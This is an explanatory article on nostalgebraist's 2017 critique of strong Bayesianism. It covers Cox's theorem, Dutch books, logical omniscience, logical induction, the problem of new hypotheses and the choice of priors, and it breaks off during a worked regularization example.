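# nostalgebraist's critique of Bayesianism as an ideal of reasoning

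## The Bayesian position before 2017

The Tumblr post "bayes: a kinda-sorta masterpost" (nostalgebraist, June 2017) argues at length against the view that Bayesian probability is the single correct way to reason. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist writes about statistics, machine learning and philosophy, and has also published web novels.

Bayesianism, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, starts from the idea that belief comes in degrees. Someone can be sure they are alive today, fairly confident they will live until the next conference, and less confident that their talk there will go well. Bayesians call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the field as the study of the norms that govern credences, including how they should change with new evidence.

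The post brought together older arguments. Later the same month, *One-Magisterium Bayes* (tristanm, 2017) defended the Bayesian side on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place. nostalgebraist replied in the comments that several years of Tumblr posts, written mostly for fun, already contained scattered anti-Bayesian arguments.

### The two parts of the method

"The Bayesian machinery," as nostalgebraist calls it, is a set of mathematical tools for working out how new evidence should change a person's knowledge, provided the person can put that knowledge into a particular form. The post divides the machinery into a synchronic part, which covers how credences fit together at one moment, and a diachronic part, which covers how they change over time. Philosophers call these Probabilism and the Principle of Conditionalization.

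For the synchronic part a reasoner needs a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For one roll of a die there are six. The credences in them must not be negative and must add up to 1. The credence in any broader statement is the total for the possibilities in which it holds, so someone who gives each face 1/6 must give "the number is even" 1/2. The sum rule follows:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

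The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases where both are true. With two fair dice, the probability that at least one lands on three is 1/6 + 1/6 − 1/36, or 11/36.

Another consequence is that "A and B" is never more probable than A. Whenever A is true, it is true either with B or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). Since the last term cannot be negative, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Similarly, if A logically implies B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B). These inequalities seem obvious, but much of the 2017 post depends on how many of them a person's beliefs would have to satisfy at once.

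The diachronic part rests on Bayes' theorem. Write H for a hypothesis, E for a piece of evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given that E is true. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives the example of a screening programme in which 20% of patients have a disease. The test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 30% of those who do not. Of 100 patients, 20 are ill and 18 of those test positive, while 80 are healthy and 24 of those test positive. So 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are ill, and a positive result raises a patient's probability of illness from 20% to 18/42, or about 43%.

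In the same example, a reasoner who conditionalizes drops every possibility that the evidence rules out (the 58 patients who tested negative) and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The ratio between the remaining possibilities, 18 to 24, doesn't change. Bayes' theorem by itself is arithmetic about a single set of credences, and nobody in this dispute rejects it. The Bayesian norm adds that once one learns E, one's new credence in H should be the old P(H | E).

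Some philosophers object that this procedure treats the evidence as certain. tristanm replies that doubt about the evidence can enter the calculation as another probability, and gives the example of a die that a friend rolls out of sight. If the friend says the number is even and is certainly right, the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. If the friend's report makes it only 90% probable that the number is even, the probability of a six is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.3.

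### Strong and weak Bayesianism

What nostalgebraist calls weak Bayesianism is the view, held by some people in statistics and machine learning, that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool. Strong Bayesianism is the philosophical claim that these methods are the single correct way to do statistics, science and inductive inference in general. On the strong view, Bayes is the active ingredient in good thinking, as aspirin is in willow bark. People used willow bark as a remedy long before anyone had isolated aspirin, and in the same way a scientist who reasons well is being Bayesian on this view, knowingly or not.

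The post calls the strong view "dead wrong". Its author allows that the weak view may well be true, but wants an explanation of why the tools work that doesn't judge them by how Bayesian they are. This matters for everything that follows because a strong Bayesian can answer any success of a rival method by saying that the method is really Bayesian.

The post names two strong Bayesians, E. T. Jaynes and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jaynes, a physicist, argued in his 1990 paper *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express what a person can logically infer from incomplete information. He called mistaking them for physical properties of the world the mind projection fallacy. One of the paper's calculations concerns events that arrive at random at a steady rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. Someone who knows the total for an hour can estimate how many clicks came in the first ten minutes,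 because each click had a one-in-six chance of falling there. Knowing the true rate would not improve the estimate, even though the rate is the only physical cause at work and the hour's total did not cause the earlier count.

Jaynes concluded from this that "Bayesians already have the solution" to the problem scientists face, which is to make the best estimate from the data they have. He thought this problem more important than the one addressed by orthodox statisticians, who define probability as long-run frequency and judge a method by how it would perform over many repetitions. But he did not extend the claim to conceiving the right hypothesis, which he called the highest form of creativity and attributed to the scientist's educated imagination.

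Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong, extended the claim from statistics to thinking in general. In writings from 2005 onwards, he compared probability to a lump of clay of fixed weight. A person who wants more of it on one outcome must take it from another, and a theory that could explain any outcome spreads the clay too thin to predict anything. He also required that a rule for scoring predictions give two forecasts the same total whether the examiner marks them separately or as one. If someone gives 60% to a green light and then 25% to a blue light following it, the joint forecast is 15%. Because the probabilities multiply but the scores must add, he used the logarithm of the probability as the score. Yudkowsky based theses about rationality and the philosophy of science on these ideas, but conceded that the theses did not represent a consensus among Bayesian researchers.

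According to tristanm, one of Yudkowsky's main motives for writing the Sequences, the essay series that shaped LessWrong, was to argue for a unified account of reasoning, because such an account makes it more credible that machines could reproduce intelligence. In 2024, the site's reference page *Bayes’ Theorem* still described the theorem as "commonly regarded as the foundation of consistent rational reasoning under uncertainty".

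### Three results in its defence

Bayesians have mathematical reasons for thinking their method is special. Of these, Jaynes relied most on Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. tristanm lists the theorem's requirements as Jaynes put them: degrees of plausibility are real numbers, they agree qualitatively with common sense, and they are consistent. According to the theorem, any system that meets these requirements is probability theory, up to a relabelling of the scale. The theorem applies to any statement that could be true or false, so a Bayesian may assign a probability to a scientific theory as readily as to a coin toss.

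David Chapman, whose Meaningness page *Probability theory does not extend logic* examines Cox's theorem at length, points out that Cox's original proof was faulty. Later authors have repaired it, but their repairs need technical assumptions that not everybody finds intuitive. A more basic difficulty is that the theorem requires each probability to be a single real number. This excludes someone who can say only that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.8, even though that person has broken no rule of logic. Chapman adds that the result covers only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". That logic cannot express the inference from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal", because it doesn't represent the structure inside each sentence. Chapman traces to Jaynes the belief that Cox had extended all of logic. He is milder about probability theory in practice, and suspects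 that where it fails, its rivals fail too.

The Dutch book argument uses bets instead. It mainly assumes that a credence fixes a fair price, so someone with credence 0.75 in A will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. This person will buy tickets on both for $105 and collect $100 whether or not A is true, a certain loss of $5. Anyone whose credences break the probability rules is open to a set of bets like this, called a Dutch book. The argument concludes that credences ought to obey the rules, because nobody should be open to a certain loss. A related argument supports conditionalization.

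People can reject the assumption about prices. Someone who hates gambling may be very confident in A and still reasonably refuse a cheap ticket. The argument may also give the wrong kind of reason, since losing money is a practical misfortune and the conclusion is about what to believe. One reply is that incoherent betting only reveals an existing fault in the beliefs. This has some force, but it gives up part of the argument's appeal, which was that people didn't first have to agree on what a fault in belief is.

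Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, is about decisions. It assumes a fixed set of possible states of the world, a set of available policies, and a known payoff for each policy in each state, along with some technical conditions. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under these assumptions, every undominated policy is the best policy for a Bayesian with some prior.

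For example, suppose policy X yields 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, Y yields the reverse, and Z yields 4 either way. Tossing a fair coin to choose between X and Y yields 5 on average in either weather, so it dominates Z. No credence in rain makes Z the best choice, because at least one of X and Y always has an expected payoff of 5 or more. If Z yields 6 instead, nothing dominates it, and it is the best choice for anyone whose credence in rain is between 0.4 and 0.6.

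In the LessWrong discussion of nostalgebraist's post, one defender of Bayes used the theorem to argue that game theorists lose little by assuming Bayesian players. But the theorem does not specify which prior to hold, and an undominated policy can still rest on a foolish prior. Like the other two results, it assumes that somebody has already laid out the possibilities. The main dispute after 2017 was whether this assumption makes the theorem irrelevant to real decisions.

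### Earlier quarrels

By the time of the post, academic statisticians had largely stopped fighting over Bayesian versus frequentist methods. tristanm, a Bayesian, wrote that most had come to accept both, and was dismayed to see LessWrong's readers, who call themselves rationalists, reopen the debate.

Chapman had been criticizing Bayesianism on Meaningness since at least 2013, with a different complaint. After watching a video by Julia Galef, a prominent popularizer of these ideas, he concluded that the popular version was too crude for the technical rebuttal he had been planning. In his account, "Pop Bayesianism" amounted to "don't be so sure of your beliefs", advice that does not need Bayes' theorem, and its followers treated the theorem as a holy mystery. *What Bayesianism taught me*, a reply on LessWrong, took his charge to be that Bayesians dressed up common sense as intimidating mathematics.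 The blogger Scott Alexander also replied, in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* on Slate Star Codex. Alexander had first offered the weak defence that a philosophy need not be mainly about what it is named after, just as Baptists are not mainly about baptism. He later decided this was too pessimistic and held that Bayesianism was a genuine theory of knowledge.

Chapman's charge that Bayesianism is trivial is hard to reconcile with nostalgebraist's charge that it is false. If Bayesianism is only a reminder to be modest, it contains little to refute. In the 2017 post, nostalgebraist takes the doctrine literally, as a substantive claim about how all sound inference works.

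In 2015, a calculator for estimating how much to worry about AI risk started a dispute about putting numbers on beliefs. The calculator, released by a research group called the Global Priorities Project, offered a choice of probabilities from 90% down to 0.01% for dangerous superintelligence within a century. Critics on Facebook and Tumblr said the lowest figure was far too high and asked for one in a million or less. Alexander replied in "On Overconfidence", on Slate Star Codex, that hardly anyone is justified in giving such a number. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. To justify one-in-a-million confidence, a forecaster would have to fill 27 volumes the length of *War and Peace* with equally difficult predictions and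 make only one mistake.

Trivia questions are an imperfect guide to forecasts about technology, and Alexander accepted that extreme numbers are sometimes right. Anyone can be a million to one sure that a given lottery ticket will lose, because there is a model of the lottery, with one winner among a known number of tickets. Without such a model, he argued, the number goes wrong because of what the forecaster has left out. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone alive, and a 1% chance that they would then build human-level AI. That route alone gives a chance of one in ten thousand. Anyone who put the chance of human-level AI at one in a million would be taking a position on both questions, probably without having thought about either.

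Alexander's remedy was to make the probability less extreme. He dismissed the argument that some uncertainty cannot be measured and so should not be given a number, because an investment bank loses the same money either way. nostalgebraist also starts from the fact that giving a probability for one claim commits a person to views on many others they have never considered, but concludes that the number may not have described their beliefs in the first place.

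## Hypotheses that nobody has listed

In sections 7 and 7b of the 2017 post, nostalgebraist argues that a stated probability may not describe anyone's beliefs. The argument concerns ordinary hypotheses that a person would understand at once if someone mentioned them. The post then discusses the separate problem of ideas that nobody has yet conceived.

### Dice and elections

The post starts with a die roll, where every hypothesis about the result is a set of faces. "Two or five" is {2, 5}, and "odd" is {1, 3, 5}. Counting faces gives the probability of each hypothesis, before and after new evidence. For example, once someone learns that the result is odd, "two or five" has probability 1/3, because five is the only one of the three remaining faces in its set.

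These sums need no consistency check. "Two or five" cannot be less probable than "two", because its set contains the face two as well as the face five.

Contrast the die with the hypothesis, still open in 2017, that Donald Trump would win re-election in 2020. To handle this hypothesis the same way, a person would need to list every way the world might go, in the finest detail imaginable, and divide the list into worlds where Trump wins and worlds where he loses. Taken literally, that means describing each world in terms of subatomic physics.

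A Bayesian betting only on whether Trump will win the election needs just two possibilities, that he wins and that he doesn't. But a second question, such as whether a Republican will win, splits one of them, and a third splits them again. Just listing every combination of the fifty states that Trump might carry would take 2⁵⁰ entries, more than a quadrillion. People don't have such a list, but they can answer any number of these questions, and they see how two hypotheses are related as soon as they think of both.

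In a later LessWrong thread about the post, nostalgebraist stated the objection more precisely. The standard framework assumes that a reasoner who knows of a hypothesis also knows its logical relations to all the others. It also assumes that a reasoner who knows of a relation has the related hypotheses explicitly in mind. Both assumptions often fail, and nostalgebraist knew of no formal theory under which they could count as approximately true.

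This problem is closely related to what philosophers call logical omniscience, the idealization that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. In *Beliefs about unobserved*, a thesis on Bayesian philosophy, De Canson describes subjectivism as the view that agents ought to be logically omniscient and that rationality requires nothing further. De Canson grants that both claims face "seemingly conclusive objections", but argues that the critics presuppose one view of justification and that subjectivism is appealing on another.

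### The United States in 2100

An example that nostalgebraist credits to someone writing as jadagul brings the problem down to two hypotheses. Suppose a person says there is a 98% chance that the US will exist in 2100. Asked separately whether California will be a US state in 2100, the same person again says 98%. Either answer sounds reasonable alone. But California can't be a US state if there is no US, so:

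P(US exists) = P(California is a US state) + P(US exists without California)

If both probabilities are 98%, the last term is 0. So if this person learned in 2100 that California was no longer a state, they would have to be certain that the US no longer existed.

The two figures are consistent with the rules of probability, but they conflict with the person's belief that the US could lose California and continue to exist.

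People may give the US and California the same probability because they round their numbers, but differences too small for anyone to feel determine whether the country's survival without California is impossible, doubtful or almost certain. If the US gets 98% and California 97%, that leaves 1% for a US without California. The probability that the US still exists if California is not a state is then only 1/3 (1% out of 3%). With 99.96% for the US and 97.96% for California, it is 98%.

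In the thread, nostalgebraist says that such numbers come from a "credence generator", a set of rules of thumb that takes in a hypothesis and returns a feeling of how plausible it is, rather than from a table of credences that a person can consult. These feelings can be ranked, but the distances between them may mean nothing. Event A might feel "very likely", event B "pretty likely", and "A and B" also "pretty likely", even though neither event implies the other.

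These are compatible as feelings, and they show only that the generator has limited resolution. The problem arises when a rule converts them into numbers, say 0.9 for "very likely" and 0.8 for "pretty likely". B and "A and B" then both have probability 0.8, so B without A has probability zero. nostalgebraist calls this a conjunction fallacy. Strictly, the fallacy is to rank "A and B" above B, and here the two are equal, but the person still doesn't believe the result.

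The person can repair the numbers, but nostalgebraist compares this to plugging one leak only for others to appear. Suppose the repaired figures are 98% for the US, 97% for California and 97% for Texas. The chance that at least one of the two is a state cannot exceed 98%, so by the sum rule the chance that both are is at least 97 + 97 − 98, or 96%. Someone who felt that the chance of both was nearer 93% must now change one of the four numbers, and each of those is related to further hypotheses. nostalgebraist expects this to go on indefinitely, and concludes that the reported numbers don't reflect a person's actual beliefs even approximately.

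nostalgebraist does use probabilities for decisions. One can work out that a plan is worth trying only if A is more than 97% probable, and then ask whether A feels that likely. This takes a single conversion between a number and a feeling, for one purpose, and it can be useful even if the same conversion would fail elsewhere.

### A noticed implication as evidence

Another commenter in the thread thought the argument set too high a standard. On this view, a person's real beliefs are the odds at which they would bet at each moment, however messy, and correcting an inconsistency among them is ordinary Bayesian updating. Someone who has not thought about how two sentences are connected is like someone holding them in sealed envelopes. When they see the connection, they learn something and revise their odds.

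nostalgebraist doubted that standard Bayesian theory could do this. If it could, the research on how to reason without logical omniscience would be superfluous. The method would also need quantities such as the probability of A given that A implies B, and a person would have to guess those with the same rules of thumb.

The commenter answered with a calculation. If "A implies B" means only that A is not true while B is false, then it has a probability like any other statement:

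P(A implies B) = P(A and B) + P(not A)

Let A be "California is a US state in 2100" and B be "the US exists in 2100". The person starts by giving each a probability of 98% and treating them as independent, so they multiply probabilities to get the probability of each combination. When they notice that A implies B, they remove the combination "A and not B" and divide the probabilities of the other three by their sum, 0.9804.

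| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US exists, California a state | 96.04% | 97.96% |
| US exists, California not a state | 1.96% | 2.00% |
| No US, California a state | 1.96% | 0% |
| No US, California not a state | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The final probability is 97.96% for California and 97.96% + 2.00%, or 99.96%, for the US. The two probabilities have moved apart, as they should, and a US without California is possible again. The commenter admitted that the figures might still look fake, since the probability for the US moved much further than the one for California, but attributed this to an uninformed starting prior and expected more data to correct it.

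nostalgebraist conceded that the procedure was possible, and explained the oversight by a habit of thinking in the terms of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. In that picture hypotheses are sets from the start, as with the die, and an implication is one set lying inside another, so no probability is left for its failing. Jaynes worked with sentences instead, which allows a reasoner to treat an implication as a fact that might have been otherwise.

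The remaining objection was that the starting prior never described anybody's beliefs. It assigns a probability of 1.96% to California being a state of a country that doesn't exist. Anyone who asked themselves whether they believed that line of the table would immediately notice the implication. Before that, nostalgebraist suggests, the line was "not even filled in". An independent prior isn't neutral, even for someone who hasn't thought about the connection, because it gives the implication a probability of 98.04% when the right figure is 100%.

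This seems to describe people correctly. It is less damaging to Bayesianism if the prior only has to be a starting point that leads a reasoner to sensible beliefs, and nostalgebraist went on to test whether it does.

### Chains of implications

The test was a short computer program that applied the commenter's procedure to longer chains, in which each claim implies the next. For example, "Sacramento is the capital of the US state of California in 2100" implies "California is a US state in 2100", which implies "the US exists in 2100". Suppose all three start at 0.7 and are independent. Of the eight combinations of true and false, the two implications leave four, because once a claim is true every later one must be true as well:

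- all three true: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343
- only Sacramento false: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147
- only the US claim true: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063
- all three false: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

These add up to 0.58. The US exists in all but the last, so its probability is now 0.553/0.58, or 0.95. California has risen to 0.84 and Sacramento has fallen to 0.59. The person has become 95% sure that the US will exist in 2100 just by thinking of two narrower claims, without learning anything about the US. nostalgebraist found that the broadest claim reaches 0.99 in a chain of five claims and 0.99988 in a chain of ten. Since anyone can invent long chains, the procedure would lead to absurd confidence.

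nostalgebraist ran the program again with every claim starting at 0.5, and took the result to show that the growing confidence doesn't depend on an initial leaning. That is true, but the growth is far slower. In a chain of n claims, n + 1 combinations survive, one for each place where the chain can switch from false to true and one in which everything is false. At 0.5 they are all equally probable, and the last claim is false in only one, so its probability is n/(n + 1). That is 0.75 for three claims and 0.91 for ten. To reach 0.99988 would take more than 8,000 claims. From 0.7, each extra claim cuts the odds against the last one to roughly 3/7 of what they were, so the initial leaning does most of the work.

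The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose the person gives half their credence to the claims being independent and half to their being either all true, with probability 0.7, or all false, with probability 0.3. Each claim still starts at 0.7. For three claims, the four surviving combinations have probabilities of 0.5215, 0.0735, 0.0315 and 0.1635, which add up to 0.79. After renormalizing, the last claim's probability also rounds to 0.79, rather than 0.95.

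| Claims in the chain | Start at 0.7, independent | Start at 0.5, independent | Start at 0.7, half the credence on a shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.99988 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Under the mixed prior, the probability of the last claim moves back towards 0.7 as the chain gets longer. This is because ten independent claims would fit the chain only about 5% of the time, while claims with a shared fate always fit it, so noticing the implications is strong evidence against independence. Even 1% credence in a shared fate keeps the probability of the last of ten claims down to 0.95.

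So the absurd confidence comes from assuming independence with no room for doubt, which a Bayesian doesn't have to do. But the better prior came from thinking about how the claims are related, which the independent prior was supposed to let the reasoner postpone. This is quick for three claims about California but much harder for all the claims a person might consider. In that case the calculation supports nostalgebraist, because a reasoner can't fill the unexamined part of the table with a convenient default and count on later updates to correct it.

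### Misleading sequences

The commenter compared the chain to evidence chosen by an adversary. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and shows you only the heads. If you believe they chose which tosses to show without regard to the results, you will conclude that the coin favours heads. The commenter argued that no method is immune to this, and that the Bayesian remedy is to assign some probability from the start to the possibility that the evidence was selected. Likewise, a person who hears only of claims lying between A and Z should suspect that someone is leaving out others that would temper the result.

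Adding other claims does change the probabilities of those already listed. If two claims each start at 0.7 and the first implies the second, the second ends at 0.89. Adding a third claim, also starting at 0.7, that the second implies lowers the second to 0.84. The commenter did not work out the full remedy, which was too complicated for a quick calculation.

nostalgebraist replied that the problem doesn't need an adversary, and quoted "All Mathematicians are Trollable", a post by the researcher Abram Demski. It concerns reasoners who update on mathematical proofs, and whom a troll could mislead by choosing the order in which to show them. Demski was less worried about trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves, and asked whether there are principles for deciding which proofs to look at next.

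Suppose someone gives A a probability of 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. They then notice that A implies a new claim, which they had put at 50% and treated as independent of A. This rules out half of the cases in which A is true, so A drops to 54%. After three such discoveries, the odds are 7 to 24 and A is at 23%. Discovering that a new claim follows if A is false has the opposite effect, and three of those discoveries bring A back to 70%. If both kinds turned up at random and equally often, the odds would wander without ever settling. This worried nostalgebraist, who expected that logical facts would sometimes arrive in runs of mostly one kind, even when nobody was choosing them, and would push a probability far up or down.

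One known construction, the Eisenstat prior, makes the order irrelevant. It treats each logical observation as a random draw from a fixed distribution, subject only to consistency with the earlier draws. Learning that A implies B then no longer rules out some of the ways A might have been true. nostalgebraist accepted that this works within its limits but found it hard to reconcile with how people think about mathematics. For example, many people doubt that P = NP, the proposition that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They doubt it partly because so many ways it could have been true have failed, a reason that carries no weight under the Eisenstat prior. nostalgebraist also did not know how to apply the construction, even roughly, to a practical decision. The exchange ended with the judgement that no standard Bayesian answer existed yet.

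### Logical induction

By then researchers had a more ambitious theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A person may know the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a very large number is prime. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), an introduction to this work, discusses what makes one assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements more reasonable than another, and how easy it is to find a reasonable one.

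*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Suppose a long computation will output a whole number. If a share in "the number is divisible by four" costs 60 cents and one in "the number is even" costs 55, a trader can sell the first, buy the second and keep 5 cents. The trader cannot lose, because whenever the first share pays out, so does the second. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

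Traders can't exploit mistakes like this forever in such a market, and in the limit its prices obey the rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the prices come to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before the market has the resources to check the statements. Unlike the ideal Bayesian, the market doesn't need all the logical relations in advance.

nostalgebraist did not think that logical inductors fix the problem in section 7, but said so only in a parenthesis and without giving reasons. The use nostalgebraist made of them was different. If the lack of logical omniscience didn't matter, nobody would need a theory of logical induction, and the existence of the field shows that it does.

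One detailed criticism came from IAFF User 240, a forum commenter who had written a Tumblr post about the paper. The commenter accepted the theorems but objected to the criterion. If no trader can profit without limit, the market will eventually correct each exploitable mistake, but there is no limit on how long that takes. The guarantees also hold for one trader at a time, so there may be no date by which the market has corrected all the mistakes that someone cares about. IAFF User 240 compared this with searching for the root of an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order, which is a bad method even though it eventually gets as close as one likes. If the algorithm stopped admitting new traders after some astronomically large number, it would lose all its guarantees, yet no one alive would ever see a different output.

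Defenders answered that the paper proves that such an algorithm can exist, but does not offer one for practical use. They added that no method can set a common deadline, because two models that first disagree at a very late date look the same until then. The algorithm does limit how many times over each trader can multiply its money, but not how late the market's mistakes can come. The limit on gains is looser for traders that start with less, so they can win many bets before the market catches up. Another participant pointed out that no computable rule could determine how long to run the algorithm before a given probability is close to its final value. Such a rule would provide a mechanical way to separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, which logicians have shown is impossible.

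So logical induction offers little help to someone deciding this week how likely California is to remain a state. Its supporters have wanted more from it. *Radical Probabilism*, a later essay, returns to an earlier attempt to explain the theory's practical implications, and says that if the attempt had really succeeded, one would expect new tools for everyday probabilistic reasoning that openly violate Bayes' law.

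## New ideas and the choice of priors

Section 8 of the 2017 post, "The problem of new ideas", concerns ideas that a person has no way to think of yet. These are a harder case than a claim about California in 2100, which anyone can understand as soon as somebody mentions it. An astronomer in the 1880s could know that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts, but had no way to think of general relativity, which Einstein used to explain the shift in 1915. The astronomer had no credence in general relativity, high or low, so no observation could raise it.

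Suppose someone considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 50% of the time or 60% of the time, and thinks them equally probable. In fact the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and 100 tosses give 70 heads. That result is 432 times as probable under the 60% hypothesis as under the 50% one, so this person ends up 99.8% sure of the 60% hypothesis, which is false. The arithmetic is correct, but it can only move probability between the two hypotheses the person considered.

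Now the person thinks of 70%. The tosses are 8.7 times as probable under this hypothesis as under 60%. If the two hypotheses had started with equal probabilities, the new one would now be about 90% probable (ignoring the 50% hypothesis, which hardly matters any more). If it had started with a hundredth of the other's probability, it would now be about 8% probable. Bayes' theorem can work with either prior, but the person never assigned one. They have to decide how plausible they would have found the idea before they thought of it, when they have already seen the data that suggested it.

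In the comments on tristanm's defence of Bayes, one reader objected that Bayes offers no method for generating hypotheses, let alone a method sure to reach the true hypothesis in reasonable time. Another treated generating hypotheses and deciding what counts as evidence as separate parts of reasoning, and held only that correct inference must approximate Bayes. Jaynes took much the same view when he left the hypothesis to the scientist's imagination. This position is sensible but weaker than strong Bayesianism, because if conceiving the right theory is a large part of science, updating can't be the only thing that makes science work.

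### Leaving room for the unknown

Some philosophers have tried to fit new theories into the framework by reserving some probability for "none of the above". Jaynes also recommended including an improbable alternative. Suppose an inspector assigns a probability of 10/11 to a sixth of the parts in a batch being defective, and 1/11 to a third being defective. The inspector also assigns a probability of one in a million to the machine having broken and 99% of the parts being bad. This makes no difference with an ordinary batch, but after eleven bad parts in a row, the broken machine is the most probable explanation.

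This works because the reserve hypothesis comes with a prediction, which a real "none of the above" lacks. To update "none of the above", a reasoner needs the probability of the evidence given that every theory anyone has thought of is wrong, and nobody knows how to calculate that. The reserve also doesn't determine how much probability a new theory should get. If a reasoner sets aside 10%, they could reasonably give the first new theory 1% or 9%.

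There are also rules for revising probabilities when a person becomes aware of a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Someone who thinks theory A twice as probable as theory B must still think so after hearing of theory C. The rule does not determine C's probability. If C gets 10%, A gets 60% and B gets 30%. If C gets 40%, A gets 40% and B gets 20%.

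The rule can also give wrong results for the old theories. A detective thinks the butler twice as likely as the gardener to be the thief, because only the butler had a key to the door. The detective then realizes that the thief could have climbed through a window. There is no new evidence, yet the gardener should now look almost as suspicious as the butler. A defender could limit the rule to new ideas that have no bearing on the old comparison, but somebody would still have to judge which ideas those are.

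Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that starts with every hypothesis a computer program could express, would avoid the problem, but nobody can run it.

### Selection without variation

Section 8b of the post, "The natural selection analogy", compares updating to natural selection. Natural selection spreads variants that reproduce well, but mutation and other processes have to create them. Updating likewise favours hypotheses that predict well, but something else has to supply them.

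The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out a mathematical version in *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009). In the simplest model of selection, a variant's share of the population changes from one generation to the next like this:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Bayes' theorem has the same form. The shares are the probabilities of the hypotheses, and the fitness of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to the evidence. If two variants are equally common and leave 6 and 5 offspring each, the first one's share rises from 1/2 to 6/11. If the hypotheses that the coin lands heads 60% and 50% of the time are equally probable and the coin lands heads once, the first one's probability also rises from 1/2 to 6/11. *Bayesian inference and natural selection* reports the same equation in a population genetics textbook, where it describes how the frequencies of versions of a gene change.

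Shalizi notes that the equation has no mutation, no recombination and no sex. It is also a very limited case of selection, because a hypothesis does not predict any better or worse for being popular, while an animal's fitness can depend on what the rest of the population is doing. He went on to show that, under certain conditions, the probability ends up on the available hypotheses closest to the true process even when all of them are wrong, as it did for the person who had thought only of 50% and 60%.

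An early version of his proof implied that Bayesian learning always succeeds, which he knew to be false. He had overlooked that a learner can keep favoring models that fit past data but predict badly. For example, a model might memorize the first 13,127 observations and predict that they will repeat forever. It fits the data perfectly until the repetition fails, and by then another model has memorized the first 26,254. The prior has to keep such models from dominating, preferably without ruling them out, since a sequence might really repeat.

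The analogy is a weaker objection to Bayesianism than it may seem, because biologists don't think less of natural selection for needing mutation to supply the variants. But the memorizing models show that even selecting among existing hypotheses depends on a good prior.

### Where priors come from

Section 9 is titled "Where do priors come from?" Yudkowsky once answered the question with "Never ask that question" in a joke FAQ, which *Finding good priors is a sloved issue* reposts. In the same FAQ, he wrote that many common priors are in the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*.

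The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists two basic ingredients of Bayesian inference, the likelihoods (how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence) and the prior plausibility of the hypotheses. A precise theory often determines its likelihoods but not its prior.

One answer is that priors are what a person believes. In a comment on *What is a prior distribution* (2012), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, a self-described pragmatic subjectivist says that honestly trying to write down one's beliefs quite often gives good results, though some situations are too complex. The commenter also asks critics where their own assumptions come from, if not from belief. Computational convenience, one possible source, would be an odd basis for a theory of rational thought.

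Another answer is to treat all possibilities as equally probable, but the resulting probabilities depend on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and therefore volumes of up to 8 cm³. The chance that a cube's edge is under 1 cm is 1/2 if every edge length is equally probable, but 1/8 if every volume is equally probable.

Bayesians often reply that enough data will make the prior irrelevant. Shalizi thinks too many people have been satisfied with a theorem by the mathematician J. L. Doob. It shows that, under reasonable-looking conditions, Bayesians give zero prior probability to failing to reach the truth, but their certainty in advance doesn't guarantee that they will reach it. David Freedman and Persi Diaconis showed that a badly chosen prior can lead to the wrong model even when the data are independent and well behaved. Shalizi adds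 that every proof of Bayesian convergence he knows requires some non-Bayesian method to converge too.

### Priors as penalties

Section 10 of the critique is titled "It's just regularization, dude". Regularization means penalizing extreme or complicated fits so that a model predicts new data better. The University of Pittsburgh's *Lecture 11 — Regularization* (2025) explains that overfitting tends to go with large coefficients, so a model can't fit noise if its coefficients are small, even if it has many of them.

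A prior can do exactly the same job. Suppose four measurements of an unknown quantity μ average 10, and each has normally distributed noise with variance 4. A Bayesian starts with a normal prior for μ, with mean 0 and variance 1. To find the most probable μ, multiply the prior by the likelihood, take logarithms and drop the constants. The answer is the μ that minimizes

Σ(yᵢ − μ)²/8 + μ²/2

where the yᵢ are the measurements. Multiplying by 8 doesn't move the minimum:

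Σ(yᵢ − μ)² + 4μ²

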